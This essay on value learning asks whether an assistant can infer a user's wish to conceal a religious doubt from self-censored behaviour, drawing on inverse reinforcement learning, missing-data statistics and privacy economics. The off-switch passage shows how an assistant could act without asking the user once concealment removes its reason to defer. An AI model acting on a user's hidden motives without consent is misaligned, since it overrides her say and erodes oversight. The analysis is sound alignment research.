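# Why a preference for concealment must itself be inferred from self-censored data

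## What would an assistant have to know to respect a wish to conceal?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which designers build a system to learn a person's goals instead of writing those goals into it. The usual reason, which Petersen (2020) gives in *Machines learning values*, is that human values look too complex to program by hand. The system learns mostly from behaviour, meaning what the person chooses, says, corrects and avoids.

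People hide some of what they want, and often they would like it to stay hidden. A considerate assistant would respect that wish, but it has to infer the wish, too, from someone who is choosing what to reveal. The assistant needs a theory of how the person conceals things to infer what they are hiding, and it seems to need a second theory to infer whether they want it to stay hidden, and then perhaps a third. Machine learning, survey research and philosophy all bear on whether this series ever ends.

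*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that observes one user's activity and condenses it into a model of the user's underlying intentions. The prompt for the final stage includes an instruction not to treat a recurring task as a preference. That is sensible, but the activity log may look the same whether a habit expresses a preference or conceals one.

### Learning from behaviour

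*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind this kind of design. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The standard formal version is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game for two players who share one reward, where only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot begins with a probability for each possibility and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Both players gain when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach it.

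For years researchers could solve only toy versions of the problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the method up to a house-building task in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. When their assistant built the walls too tall and the human broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. They note that the approach needs an accurate model of how people respond to the assistant. In Minecraft that model has to cover clumsiness and haste, but not a builder who would prefer that the assistant not learn which house she wants.

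### Mara

Mara, a hypothetical user, lives in a town where nearly everyone shares one religion. She has stopped believing but still attends every service. Her assistant, which has a year of her calendar and messages, plans her week.

An *inclination* is something a person is drawn to do or have, whether or not she acts on it or admits it. Mara is inclined to stay at home on the day of worship and stop professing the faith, an inclination we can call "her doubt". A *second-order preference* is a preference about one's own preferences or inclinations, an idea that owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desire. Mara's *wish to conceal* is a second-order preference that nobody act on her inclination or bring it into the open. Preferences can also be third-order or higher, and each step in the series, from the inclination to the wish about it to the wish about that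 wish, is a *level*.

The assistant's file on Mara consists of *self-censored data*, meaning behaviour and statements whose content depends on what she has decided not to show. To infer her inclination from the file, the assistant needs a *concealment model*, an assumed rule that links what a person wants to what she shows, including how often and why she holds back. For example, the assistant could assume that regular worshippers are believers, or that one in five of them is a doubter who keeps quiet. The same calendar leads to different conclusions about Mara under these two models.

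Checks for careless answering do not help much here. Most general assistants today learn by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the responses that human raters prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no real preference, and they look for those that do by checking whether they stay consistent over time and across equivalent wordings. Their concern is well founded, since removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But Mara has given the same answers for years, and her conduct matches them, so she would pass a consistency test even if she were concealing something.

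Suppose the assistant has nonetheless guessed the doubt correctly. It still does not know what kind of concealment it is looking at. Mara may value belonging. She likes the singing and the company, and she would go on attending and keep her doubt to herself even if nobody in town would hold it against her. This is *endorsed concealment*, which a person would keep up even if disclosure carried no penalty. Or she may be afraid of losing friends and customers, and would stop attending the week that danger passed. This is *pressured concealment*, which a person would give up if disclosure carried no penalty. (The border is less clean than the definitions, since losing the company of the town is a penalty too.)

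Mara's attendance at services fits both fear and belonging. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fear against belonging after a service equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier she is to attend if afraid than if content. She attends either way, so the multiplier is 1, and even fifty-two services leave the odds unchanged. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state the general point for assistance games: when two goals make an action equally likely, the robot learns nothing that separates them. In their example, a person is building one of two shapes out of blocks, and the first block suits both. The person resolves the ambiguity by choosing a next block that shows the robot which shape she wants, whereas Mara chooses her actions so that nobody can learn anything from them.

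### Deferring to someone who conceals

One might hope that the assistant could simply ask, and let Mara decide. The case for deferring comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. A robot can carry out a plan at once, drop it, or announce it and leave the decision to the person. Let U be the worth of the plan to her, with 0 for dropping it, and let π(U) be the probability that she lets a plan of worth U go ahead. The advantage of leaving it to her is

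Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E is the average over what the robot thinks U might be. If she approves exactly those plans that are good for her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. Deference therefore needs two things: uncertainty about what the person prefers, and the assumption that she is good at choosing in line with it.

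A person who conceals strains the second of these. Suppose the assistant is considering booking a weekend course that would give Mara a respectable excuse to miss the service. In invented figures, the booking is worth +4 to her if she attends the service out of fear and −6 if she attends for the company, and the assistant thinks the two equally likely. Booking without asking is then worth −1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking a candid Mara is worth 2, because she accepts only if she gains. But a concealing Mara may refuse in both cases, since an eager yes could give her away, and then asking is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. If the assistant later raises its estimate of fear to 70%, booking is worth +1, Δ is −1, and an assistant that followed the formula would book the course without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in general, a robot never gains by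 deferring to a person whose answer does not depend on what the plan is worth to her. Concealment can thus remove the assistant's reason to defer on the matter where Mara would most want a say.

### Three wishes that can come apart

"Respect her wish to conceal" is also ambiguous as an instruction. Mara may wish not to act on her doubt herself, that the assistant not act on it, or that nobody know of it. She may have one of these wishes without the others. She could tell her sister everything and still choose to attend, or she could be glad if her calendar filled up with weekend courses, as long as nobody ever said why.

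Designers of assistants already have to choose between these wishes, perhaps without noticing. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built from the anonymised social-media histories of 200 users. A language model infers "hidden personas" from these histories, including private worries and hobbies that the user does not share. One test then poses an ordinary question and rewards an answer that serves the deeper motive without naming it. For Mara, such an answer would keep the secret but still act on the doubt, which could override her wish that the assistant leave the matter alone. The histories come from pooled records, so nobody could ask the users whether they wanted the motive served. The benchmark also sets how much each simulated user self-censors on each app, so its model of concealment is correct by construction, while the one Mara's assistant uses could be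 wrong.

Real users seem to draw these distinctions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. Most made the participants more curious than distressed. Fifteen (7%) were accurate but uncomfortable, meaning the model was right about something the person did not want surfaced. Some participants accepted an accurate inference as long as they could restrict who used it. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 3.75 for use by the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions. The sample is small and unusually familiar with AI. Participants could also decline to discuss any inference they wanted to keep private, so the interviews are self-censored data too, and the 18 may have said least about the inferences that matter most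 here.

Secrecy is hard to keep, even for an assistant that knows Mara wants it. In *InferPriv* (2026), a model playing an adversary reads one outgoing message and makes up to three guesses at a private fact about the writer. A polite note excusing Mara from teaching the children's class might be enough for an adversary to guess her secret, even if it never mentions belief.

### Why researchers turned to higher-order preferences

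Alignment researchers met a similar problem when they asked which of a person's conflicting preferences an AI should serve. Economists use the term *revealed preferences* for the preferences that a person's choices supposedly show. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces much of machine learning's practice to that tradition. Revealed preferences often disagree with stated ones. Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists cases such as procrastinators who would prefer to get on with the work and people with prejudices they do not want to have. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human knows her true reward and tries to maximise it. Real people do not, so Armstrong argues that the design gives an AI no way to decide whether to trust what they choose or what they say. He and Sören Mindermann later proved that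 behaviour alone does not settle the question.

Observation alone cannot establish what counts as a person's preference or mistake, so an assistant also needs a *normative assumption* that defines them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this a general criticism of assistance games, arguing that they treat descriptive facts about what people do as norms for what the AI should do.

Armstrong proposed getting the missing premise from the person. The AI starts from her revealed preferences and corrects them for bias, using only her higher-order preferences to determine the correction. Something counts as a bias only if she endorses it as one at some level of preference, and higher levels overrule lower ones. For instance, most people would like their choice between two desserts not to depend on a third that they turn down. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking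 greedy is right to break that rule, and a third-order preference can allow the exception. Armstrong stipulates a limit of two levels above the ordinary second-order preference, because an unlimited series might not converge.

This is the right question to ask about Mara. If she disowns her fear as a reason for attending, the fear is a bias and the concealment is pressured. The difficulty is finding evidence of whether she does. Armstrong expects behaviour, "especially spoken behaviour", to reveal some of a person's higher-order preferences, and he suggests using last year's behaviour because the AI can no longer influence it. That protects the record from the assistant, but Mara had already edited it. Her case also lacks the warning sign Armstrong starts from, a conflict between stated and revealed preferences. Hers agree, since whatever keeps her in the pew also governs what she says about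 it.

His later work kept the levels. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a procedure that sorts a person's simple comparisons by level and combines them from the top down, so a mistake about Mara's highest wishes would affect every level below. Such wishes can also depend on circumstances. *Conditional meta-preferences* describes someone who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but to drop it if most of their social group did. Mara may likewise want her doubt hidden only while the town minds, and her behavior during that time may not reveal this condition.

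### The argument in five premises

The worry that no assistant could ever learn Mara's wish rests on five claims.

1. Nobody can read inclinations from self-censored behaviour without a concealment model. If so, the assistant needs an assumption about how people hide things before it can say whether Mara doubts at all.
2. The act of hiding does not show whether the person wants to hide. An assistant that had detected the doubt would then still have to infer the wish to conceal separately.
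3. People censor their statements about the wish to conceal as well. This supports the need for a second concealment model, one for what Mara says about her own secrecy.
4. No other evidence removes the need for an assumption that cannot be checked. The conclusion here is that the second model stays a guess, however much the assistant observes.
5. Higher-order wishes do not end the series. Asking whether Mara endorses her wish to conceal would then only call for a third model, and so on upwards.

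The regress depends on both premise 2 and premise 3. If hiding did show a wish to hide, contrary to premise 2, the assistant could honour every concealment it detected, and if people spoke freely about their secrecy, contrary to premise 3, it could ask them. But premises 1 to 3 alone show only that the assistant needs assumptions. Anyone who works with data needs them too, and can often test them against more data.

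The regress stops if either premise 4 or premise 5 fails. Premise 4 fails if further evidence, perhaps what Mara does when she is certain that nobody is watching, establishes how she conceals. The assistant could then work out whether it is dealing with fear or with belonging without moving to a higher level. Premise 5 fails if her wish at some level can be inferred without a concealment model, or if she has no further wishes above some level. In the second case, the regress would stop, but the assistant might still have only a guess about her last wish.

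## Why can hidden inclinations not be read from behaviour alone?

The main support for premise 1, the need for a concealment model, is a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what people want from what they do. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

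### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person has two parts. The *reward* R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents everything she wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into actions, and includes her intelligence, biases and bad habits. Applying p to R gives the *policy* π, which is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. (In the off-switch formula, π was the chance that she approves a plan.) The observer sees π and must infer R from it.

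Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the person's whole policy. He can predict everything the person will do and would gain nothing by watching longer, but he still cannot find the reward R. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that ignores its reward and always returns π. So for any want that one might attribute to Mara, some planner would lead a person with that want to do exactly what Mara does.

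The same gap appears in terms of probability. The chance of seeing a policy, given a reward, is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), a prior view about which planners are likely, the left-hand side has no value. To say how probable a year of unbroken attendance is if Mara doubts, one must first say how probable it is that a doubter in her position would hide it.

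An assistant that guesses a person's reward wrong could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on *regret*, the gap between the best result available and the one the assistant achieves. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose that under a reward R the best plan is worth 10, the worst is worth −10, and the assistant's plan is worth 4, so its regret is 6. If the person's real reward is −R, the assistant's plan is worth −4 and the best plan is worth 10, so its regret is 14. Whichever plan the assistant chooses, the two regrets add up to 20, the distance from best to worst, so at least one of them must be 10 or more.

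### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A planner that ignores its input seems like an illegitimate explanation of behaviour. Many theories fit any body of data, and scientists choose among them by favouring the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simplicity does not lead to the sensible account of a person. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

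Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function fit any policy. In (p_π, 0), Mara wants nothing, and her planner simply contains her timetable. In (p_g, R_π), the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Her planner is greedy, meaning it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she always gets exactly what she wants. In (−p_g, −R_π), she dislikes everything she does and always picks what she dislikes most.

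These pairs are absurd, but they are also very short. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits, including the sensible one, gives π, so a few extra lines turn a program for that pair into a program for π. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. A sensible pair has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what this person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one, but offer this only as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Program length also depends on the programming language, so they restrict their claims to languages in which simple operations such as negation are short.

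Another of their results does not need the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, the pair in which Mara wants the opposite of everything and plans as if her wants were reversed would be almost as simple, because it adds only a couple of minus signs.

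A physicist could also flip two signs in a theory so that they cancel, but nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use either version. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, contrasts two reasons for treating something as an agent with preferences: to predict what it will do, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", and to find its preferences in order to satisfy them, as in value learning. An assistant that means to help Mara takes R, discards p, and pursues R by its own means, so a sign error that made no difference to its predictions would lead it to pursue the opposite of what she wants.

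### Concealment as part of the planner

Nobody seriously supposes that Mara acts to get the opposite of what she wants, and a designer could exclude that possibility with a very mild assumption. The planner in the proof of the first theorem is harder to dismiss. It returns the same policy for every reward, which seems artificial in the general case but fairly describes a person who conceals perfectly, as Mara does when she attends worship whether or not she believes.

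A concealment model is therefore an assumption about the planner. The table gives four accounts of Mara that all produce the same calendar.

| What Mara wants | How she turns it into conduct | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To worship | She does what she wants | Keeping the day free for the service |
| To stay at home | She hides it and attends | A way out that gives nothing away |
| To stay at home, but even more to keep the town's goodwill | She does what she wants | Attending for as long as the town minds |
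| Nothing in particular | She follows habit | No change to her week would matter |

In the second account, Mara's fear of the town is part of the planner and stands between her and what she wants, while in the third the town's goodwill is one of the things she wants. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows how little behaviour helps to settle such a question. Someone bidding for chocolate first hears a random number, and her bid drifts towards it. She may be suffering from anchoring, a bias towards a figure one has just heard, or she may be fully rational and enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has heard. Armstrong adds a similar pair of stories about the pleasant sound of "sweet" and the unpleasant sound of "sour", and finds six combinations of preference and bias that all lead to the same bids, although the bidder prefers milk chocolate in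 some and dark in others.

One could run an experiment, for instance by letting the bidder choose the number herself. A rational bidder who likes naming nearby numbers should choose a low one, so that she can enjoy naming a lower price. A bidder who knows she is prone to anchoring should choose the figure she was going to bid anyway. But if she chooses that figure, we can still explain her as rational by assuming a further reward for naming her true valuation when asked. Armstrong's point is that this explanation seems contrived because we already assume a lot about people, for example that they want money and are fairly good at getting it.

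An observer of Mara would be in the same position. Suppose she skips services when she travels abroad, where no neighbour can see her. She could be a doubter who no longer has to keep up appearances, or a believer who treats a holiday as a rest from everything. To favour one explanation, the observer has to assume something about how believers behave on holiday. The theorem shows only that he needs such an assumption, which may be a good one. The mild assumptions that rule out the absurd pairs do not rule out the second account in the table, because people commonly hide unpopular beliefs.

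### Silence that depends on the answer

Statisticians face a version of this problem when people leave survey questions blank. The answers are *missing at random* if the chance of a blank depends only on what the survey recorded, and *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing answers themselves. In the hardest case, which the missing-data literature calls self-censoring, a person's true answer to a question influences whether she answers it.

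Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in Mara's town admit they do not believe, and no believer claims to be a disbeliever. Let q be the share of disbelievers who admit it. Then the town has 50/q disbelievers, and the chance that any one of the other 950 people is a hidden disbeliever is (50/q − 50)/950.

| Share who admit it (q) | Disbelievers in the town | Chance that one of the other 950 disbelieves |
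|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 100% |

Mara is one of the 950. If the assistant has no other evidence about her belief, the probability it assigns to her doubting can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on q.

More data of the same kind would not reveal q, the share of disbelievers who admit their disbelief. A survey of ten such towns might find 500 admissions among 10,000 people, which would confirm that about 5% of people admit to disbelief. But that 5% is the share who disbelieve multiplied by q, and a larger sample only measures the product more precisely. The town must have at least 50 disbelievers, and q cannot be below 0.05. Within those limits q is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Survey researchers have devised special ways of asking that aim to estimate q. An assistant that takes the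 town's answers at face value is assuming that q = 1.

Perhaps one could at least test whether people are censoring themselves. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Any model of a survey with blanks can take the form

f(r) · f(given answers | r) · f(missing answers | given answers, r),

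where r is the pattern of blanks. Only the last factor concerns answers that nobody saw, so an analyst can change it without affecting how well the model fits. Suppose the original model makes silence depend on the hidden answer. The analyst can replace its last factor with the assumption that people who left a question blank would have answered it like other people who gave the same answers elsewhere. The new model contains no self-censoring, and it fits the data exactly as well as the old one.

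In Mara's town, hidden disbelievers and sincere believers give the same answer, so we can treat all 950 people who gave it as having left the question blank. If they are like the 50 who admitted disbelief, every one of them disbelieves, which is the last row of the table. Almost nobody would accept that conclusion, even though it fits the 50 admissions perfectly.

The assumption that silence does not depend on the hidden answer did much better in a real case. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, a survey asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Many said they did not know. Since the government counted staying away as a no, analysts wanted to estimate the share who would both attend and vote yes. Counting every "don't know" as a no gave 69.4%, and counting every one as a yes gave 90.4%. An analysis in which silence depended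 on the hidden answer gave 78.2%, while two analyses without that dependence gave 88.3% and 89.2%. The actual figure was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that an analyst should normally start by assuming that answers are missing at random. But only the vote showed which model was right, since rival models could reproduce the survey's counts exactly and still give very different estimates of the missing answers. It is also unclear whether the assumption would work as well in a town where people stay silent out of fear.

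Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser (2020), in *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data*, worked out where the border lies. They mention stigma around drug use and sexuality as a reason for people not to respond. A survey becomes a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and some of the effects are decisions to answer. The analyst wants the *full law*, the joint distribution of people's true answers and their decisions to give them, which for the town would include q. The theorem requires that every pattern of answers and blanks has some chance of occurring, whatever people's true answers are. Given that, the full law is identifiable exactly when the diagram contains neither of two structures:

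- a self-censoring arrow, from the true answer to a question to the decision to answer that question;
- a "colluder", where the decision to answer one question depends both on the true answer to another and on whether the person answered that other one.

Mara's data would contain a colluder if her willingness to say why she missed choir practice depended on what she believes and on whether she had already told the assistant what she believes. A single instance of self-censoring or a single colluder is enough to block identification by any method. Unrecorded causes can also block it. If something unrecorded in Mara's upbringing made her both doubtful and guarded, her silence and her belief would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

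Nabi and colleagues point to a case the theorem leaves open, in which an analyst can recover the distribution of true answers but not the full law. That would not help in Mara's town, because anyone who knew the number of disbelievers could divide 50 by it to get q, and would then have the full law. Later statisticians treat the boundary between identifiable and unidentifiable cases as settled. *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (2025), for example, develops its method for surveys that are identifiable. An analyst also cannot use the data to test the assumption that nobody is self-censoring, because, as *Semiparametric Inference for Non-monotone Missing-Not-at-Random Data* (2019) notes, that assumption places no restriction on what one would observe.

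### How people manage to read one another

People often infer one another's wishes correctly from little except behaviour, which seems to conflict with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as well. When two people agree about what a third wants, they must share the normative assumptions introduced earlier, which go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observation.

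Most normative assumptions are too obvious for anyone to mention. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Programmers may build in such assumptions while thinking they are only correcting errors. Gorman and Armstrong express the theorem in terms of information. A planner and reward together contain more information than the policy does, so the extra information must come from somewhere other than the policy. They conclude that learning values must be at least "semi-supervised", meaning that the system needs some examples labelled with the right answer. Here, the normative assumptions serve as those examples. They doubt that anyone could write out the full list by hand, but an assistant might learn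 the assumptions from how people judge one another.

People also have evidence that the theorem leaves out, because each of us knows something of our own wants and can compare them with our own conduct. But to use this evidence to understand someone else, we have to assume that she is like us, which is again an assumption about her planner.

The reply seems right to me as an account of ordinary cases, yet it gives little comfort about concealment.

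Mara's neighbours all assume that people who worship every week believe, and that assumption keeps her safe. Their agreement about her is no sign that they are right. People ordinarily find out that they have misread someone when she complains or corrects them, but Mara lets the mistake stand. Our confidence in reading others therefore rests mostly on people who were not trying to hide anything. Even when conduct is open, observers do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

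Some normative assumptions would also settle Mara's case in a way she might reject. One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is the instruction to "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". An assistant that applied it to Mara would treat her fear of the town as a fault in her planner and so choose the second account in the table over the third.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

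Recent work examines how much one must assume to make hidden answers identifiable again. *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) explains that self-censoring had been left aside because diagrams that contain it are never identifiable without further restrictions. It welcomes a contribution by Luo and Geng, who recover identification in important cases using auxiliary variables, which are extra measurements from before or after the survey.

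An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the town's survey lets people skip the question about belief. Fifty say that they disbelieve, 450 say that they believe, everyone who answers is truthful, and 500 skip it. The survey also records where everyone grew up. Of the open disbelievers 80% grew up outside the town, against 20% of the open believers and 38% of those who skipped. Now assume that, among people with the same belief, growing up elsewhere makes no difference to whether they answer. If w is the share of disbelievers among those who skipped, then

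0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.38,

so w = 0.3. That makes 150 hidden disbelievers and 200 in all, and q is 0.25.

The result depends entirely on the assumption, which could easily be false. People who grew up elsewhere may have fewer relatives in town to upset, and so speak more freely. We could detect the error from these figures only if the share among those who skipped were below 20% or above 80%, because no mixture of the two groups could produce such a share. The method also needs an auxiliary variable that differs between believers and disbelievers. *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (2022) states a general requirement of this sort, called completeness, under which a self-censoring model of several questions at once becomes identifiable. Even with a correct q, we know more about the town than about Mara. If she skipped the question, the chance that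 she disbelieves is about 10% if she grew up locally and about 63% if she grew up elsewhere.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, reach a similar result for people who make honest mistakes when giving feedback to an AI. In an early experiment they describe, evaluators watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A designer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could infer from their approval that they liked grasping.

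In their model, the value of an outcome to a person is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights express what she cares about. Her feedback uses the same weights, but applies them to the features she believes are present. If the designer knows those beliefs, finding the weights becomes a matter of solving linear equations. Some uncertainty may remain, which they call the ambiguity:

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V).

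Here V is the set of weights the designer allows, E turns weights into feedback, and Λ turns them into true values. The term ker(E) covers changes in the weights that leave all the feedback as it was, so the ambiguity consists of the differences in true value that feedback could never reveal. A belief model is *complete* when there are none. (This is a different condition from the statisticians' completeness, though it does a similar job.)

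The same algebra can represent concealment. Suppose a service offers Mara company and worship, with weights a and b. If she rates only the service, at 3, the assistant learns that a + b = 3 and cannot separate the two. If she also rates a secular concert, which offers only company, at 1, then a = 1 and b = 2. If the model is complete, the assistant can conclude that she likes worship. Now suppose she adds c points to her rating of anything religious, to be safe. The assistant can then learn only that b + c = 2. She could be a believer who rates honestly, with b = 2 and c = 0, or a doubter who hides it, with b = −2 and c = 4. An assistant that knew c could subtract it, but one that did not could never tell which she was from ratings of services and concerts alone, however many it collected.

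Lang and Forré do not expect designers to know anyone's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can stand in for the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and is still complete. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, a preliminary proposal they have not yet tested. In Mara's case, the two requirements conflict. If the assistant leaves c open to allow for every degree of concealment, then raising b by one point and lowering c by one changes what the service is worth to her but none of her ratings, so the model is no longer complete. To make it complete again, the assistant would need either a value for c or a rating of something that involves worship, along with the assumption that Mara rated it honestly.

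## Does hiding something show that a person wants it hidden?

Suppose the assistant has settled on a concealment model and correctly concluded that Mara has doubts and hides them. According to premise 2, it still has to infer separately whether she wants them hidden. An economist might object that her behavior already shows that she does. She has kept her doubts to herself for years, even though this meant spending many mornings in church, and people rarely give better evidence of what they want. If the economist is right, the assistant doesn't need a separate model of her wish to conceal, and the regress never starts.

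### The revealed-preference reply

The economist's argument has four steps.

- (a) Mara hides her doubt deliberately, although she could disclose it.
- (b) Someone who deliberately takes one option over another prefers the one she takes.
- (c) So Mara prefers hiding her doubt to disclosing it.
- (d) To prefer hiding an inclination to disclosing it is to have a wish to conceal.

Step (a) is nearly true by definition. Grigoryeva and Robbins (2024) define concealment as deliberately withholding information from one or more people in *Every Forest Has Its Shadow*, a study of what American adults keep from one another. By that definition, nobody conceals by accident, so an assistant that knows Mara is concealing something also knows that she means to. Step (b) has exceptions, such as habit and panic, but they seem unlikely to explain years of careful behaviour.

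We should therefore accept (c). If Mara hides her doubt because she is afraid of the town, her fear gives her more reason to want the assistant to keep quiet, since she would lose friends and customers if people found out. An assistant that took concealment under pressure as permission to tell people would badly misunderstand her.

The problem is in step (d). Mara has been choosing between attending with her secret safe and staying at home with the town against her. She has never had the option of staying at home, saying why, and losing nothing by it, so we cannot tell from her choices where she ranks it. Whether she endorses her concealment or is pressured into it depends on that ranking.

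A defender of the reply could answer that all preferences depend on circumstances. A man who buys an umbrella because it rains still really wants it. On this view, Mara's wish shouldn't count for less just because it depends on her neighbours.

It shouldn't, but the assistant needs to know what the wish depends on. Someone packing for the man with the umbrella knows to leave it behind in dry weather, but Mara's assistant doesn't know whether to keep planning her week around the service if she moves to a city where nobody cares whether she goes. The assistant may also change her circumstances itself. The weekend course from the off-switch example would let her stay away without penalty. Whether that is kind or intrusive depends on how she ranks staying away without penalty, an option she has never had.

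Premise 2 therefore needs more careful wording. Hiding something shows that a person wants it hidden given the penalties she expects, but not whether she would want it hidden if she expected none. This weaker claim is enough for the regress to continue, because the assistant still has to infer what she would want without the penalties.

### When everyone hides the same thing

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Grigoryeva and Robbins cite his work on marriage within castes among several cases in which small deceptions sustain a practice that many of its followers dislike. They explain that when people keep their opinions to themselves, others can overestimate how much support a norm has and feel pressure to support it in public, which then misleads everyone else. Sociologists call this shared mistake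 *pluralistic ignorance*.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in Mara's town privately doubt their religion, and that each doubter attends services because the others seem devout. Someone who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that the town wants its services and that any doubters want to keep their doubts secret. This is correct about what people prefer given what they expect, but it is a poor guide to what they would do if they learned that 600 of them doubt, just as people's silence under a regime is a poor guide to what they will say after it falls.

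The example also shows a gap in the definition of pressured concealment. If most of Mara's neighbours are doubters too, she might face very little penalty for disclosing her doubts. But she does not know that, so it would be wrong to call her concealment endorsed just because the penalty is small. The test has to be what she would do if disclosure carried no penalty and she knew it. To apply it, the assistant needs to know what she believes about her neighbours as well as what she wants.

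### Valuing privacy for itself

Economists who study privacy draw a similar distinction between valuing privacy for its own sake (an *intrinsic* preference) and wanting to avoid the consequences of others knowing (an *instrumental* preference). Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, traces the idea that people can have both to Gary Becker, who wrote in 1980 that people might protest at an invasion of privacy both because they value privacy as a good and because it helps their crimes succeed.

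In Lin's model a consumer shares a piece of data with a firm if

−c − ΔT + P > 0,

where c is his intrinsic preference for keeping it private, ΔT is what he expects to lose if the firm learns it, and P is what the firm pays him for sharing. If he withholds the data, an observer who knows P learns only that c + ΔT is at least P. Let P be 2. A man with c = 3 and ΔT = 1 withholds, and so does a man with c = 1 and ΔT = 3. If the firm promised to make no use of the data, ΔT would fall to zero. The first man would still withhold and the second would share.

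The first man's concealment is endorsed and the second's is pressured, although the second man values privacy for itself to some degree. Concealment can also be endorsed when the reason for it is a consequence of disclosure. Mara might keep quiet to spare her mother grief, and go on doing so in a town that did not mind. Her concealment would then be endorsed, because her mother's grief is not a penalty that anyone imposes on her.

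Lin gives three reasons why ordinary behaviour cannot separate the two preferences. The consequences of sharing usually stay fixed, so researchers cannot see what people would do if those consequences changed. Requests for data also tend to come bundled with a product, so someone who keeps using Gmail after learning that Google analyses his messages may care little about privacy or may just like Gmail. Finally, to separate the preferences, a researcher would have to know the private facts of people who refuse to share them.

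Her experiment dealt with all three. Participants from an online panel first answered what looked like an ordinary market research survey about smartwatches, which also asked about matters such as their income, children and plans to buy electronics. They learned only afterwards that a smartwatch company, which Lin had invented, wanted their answers. They could choose which answers to share, but could no longer change them. For most participants, each answer they shared added one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card. In one group, sharing had no other effect. In another, the chance also rose if the shared answers showed a high income or an intention to buy, and fell if they showed the opposite. Lin took refusals in the first group as a measure of intrinsic preference, and the difference between the groups as a measure of instrumental preference.

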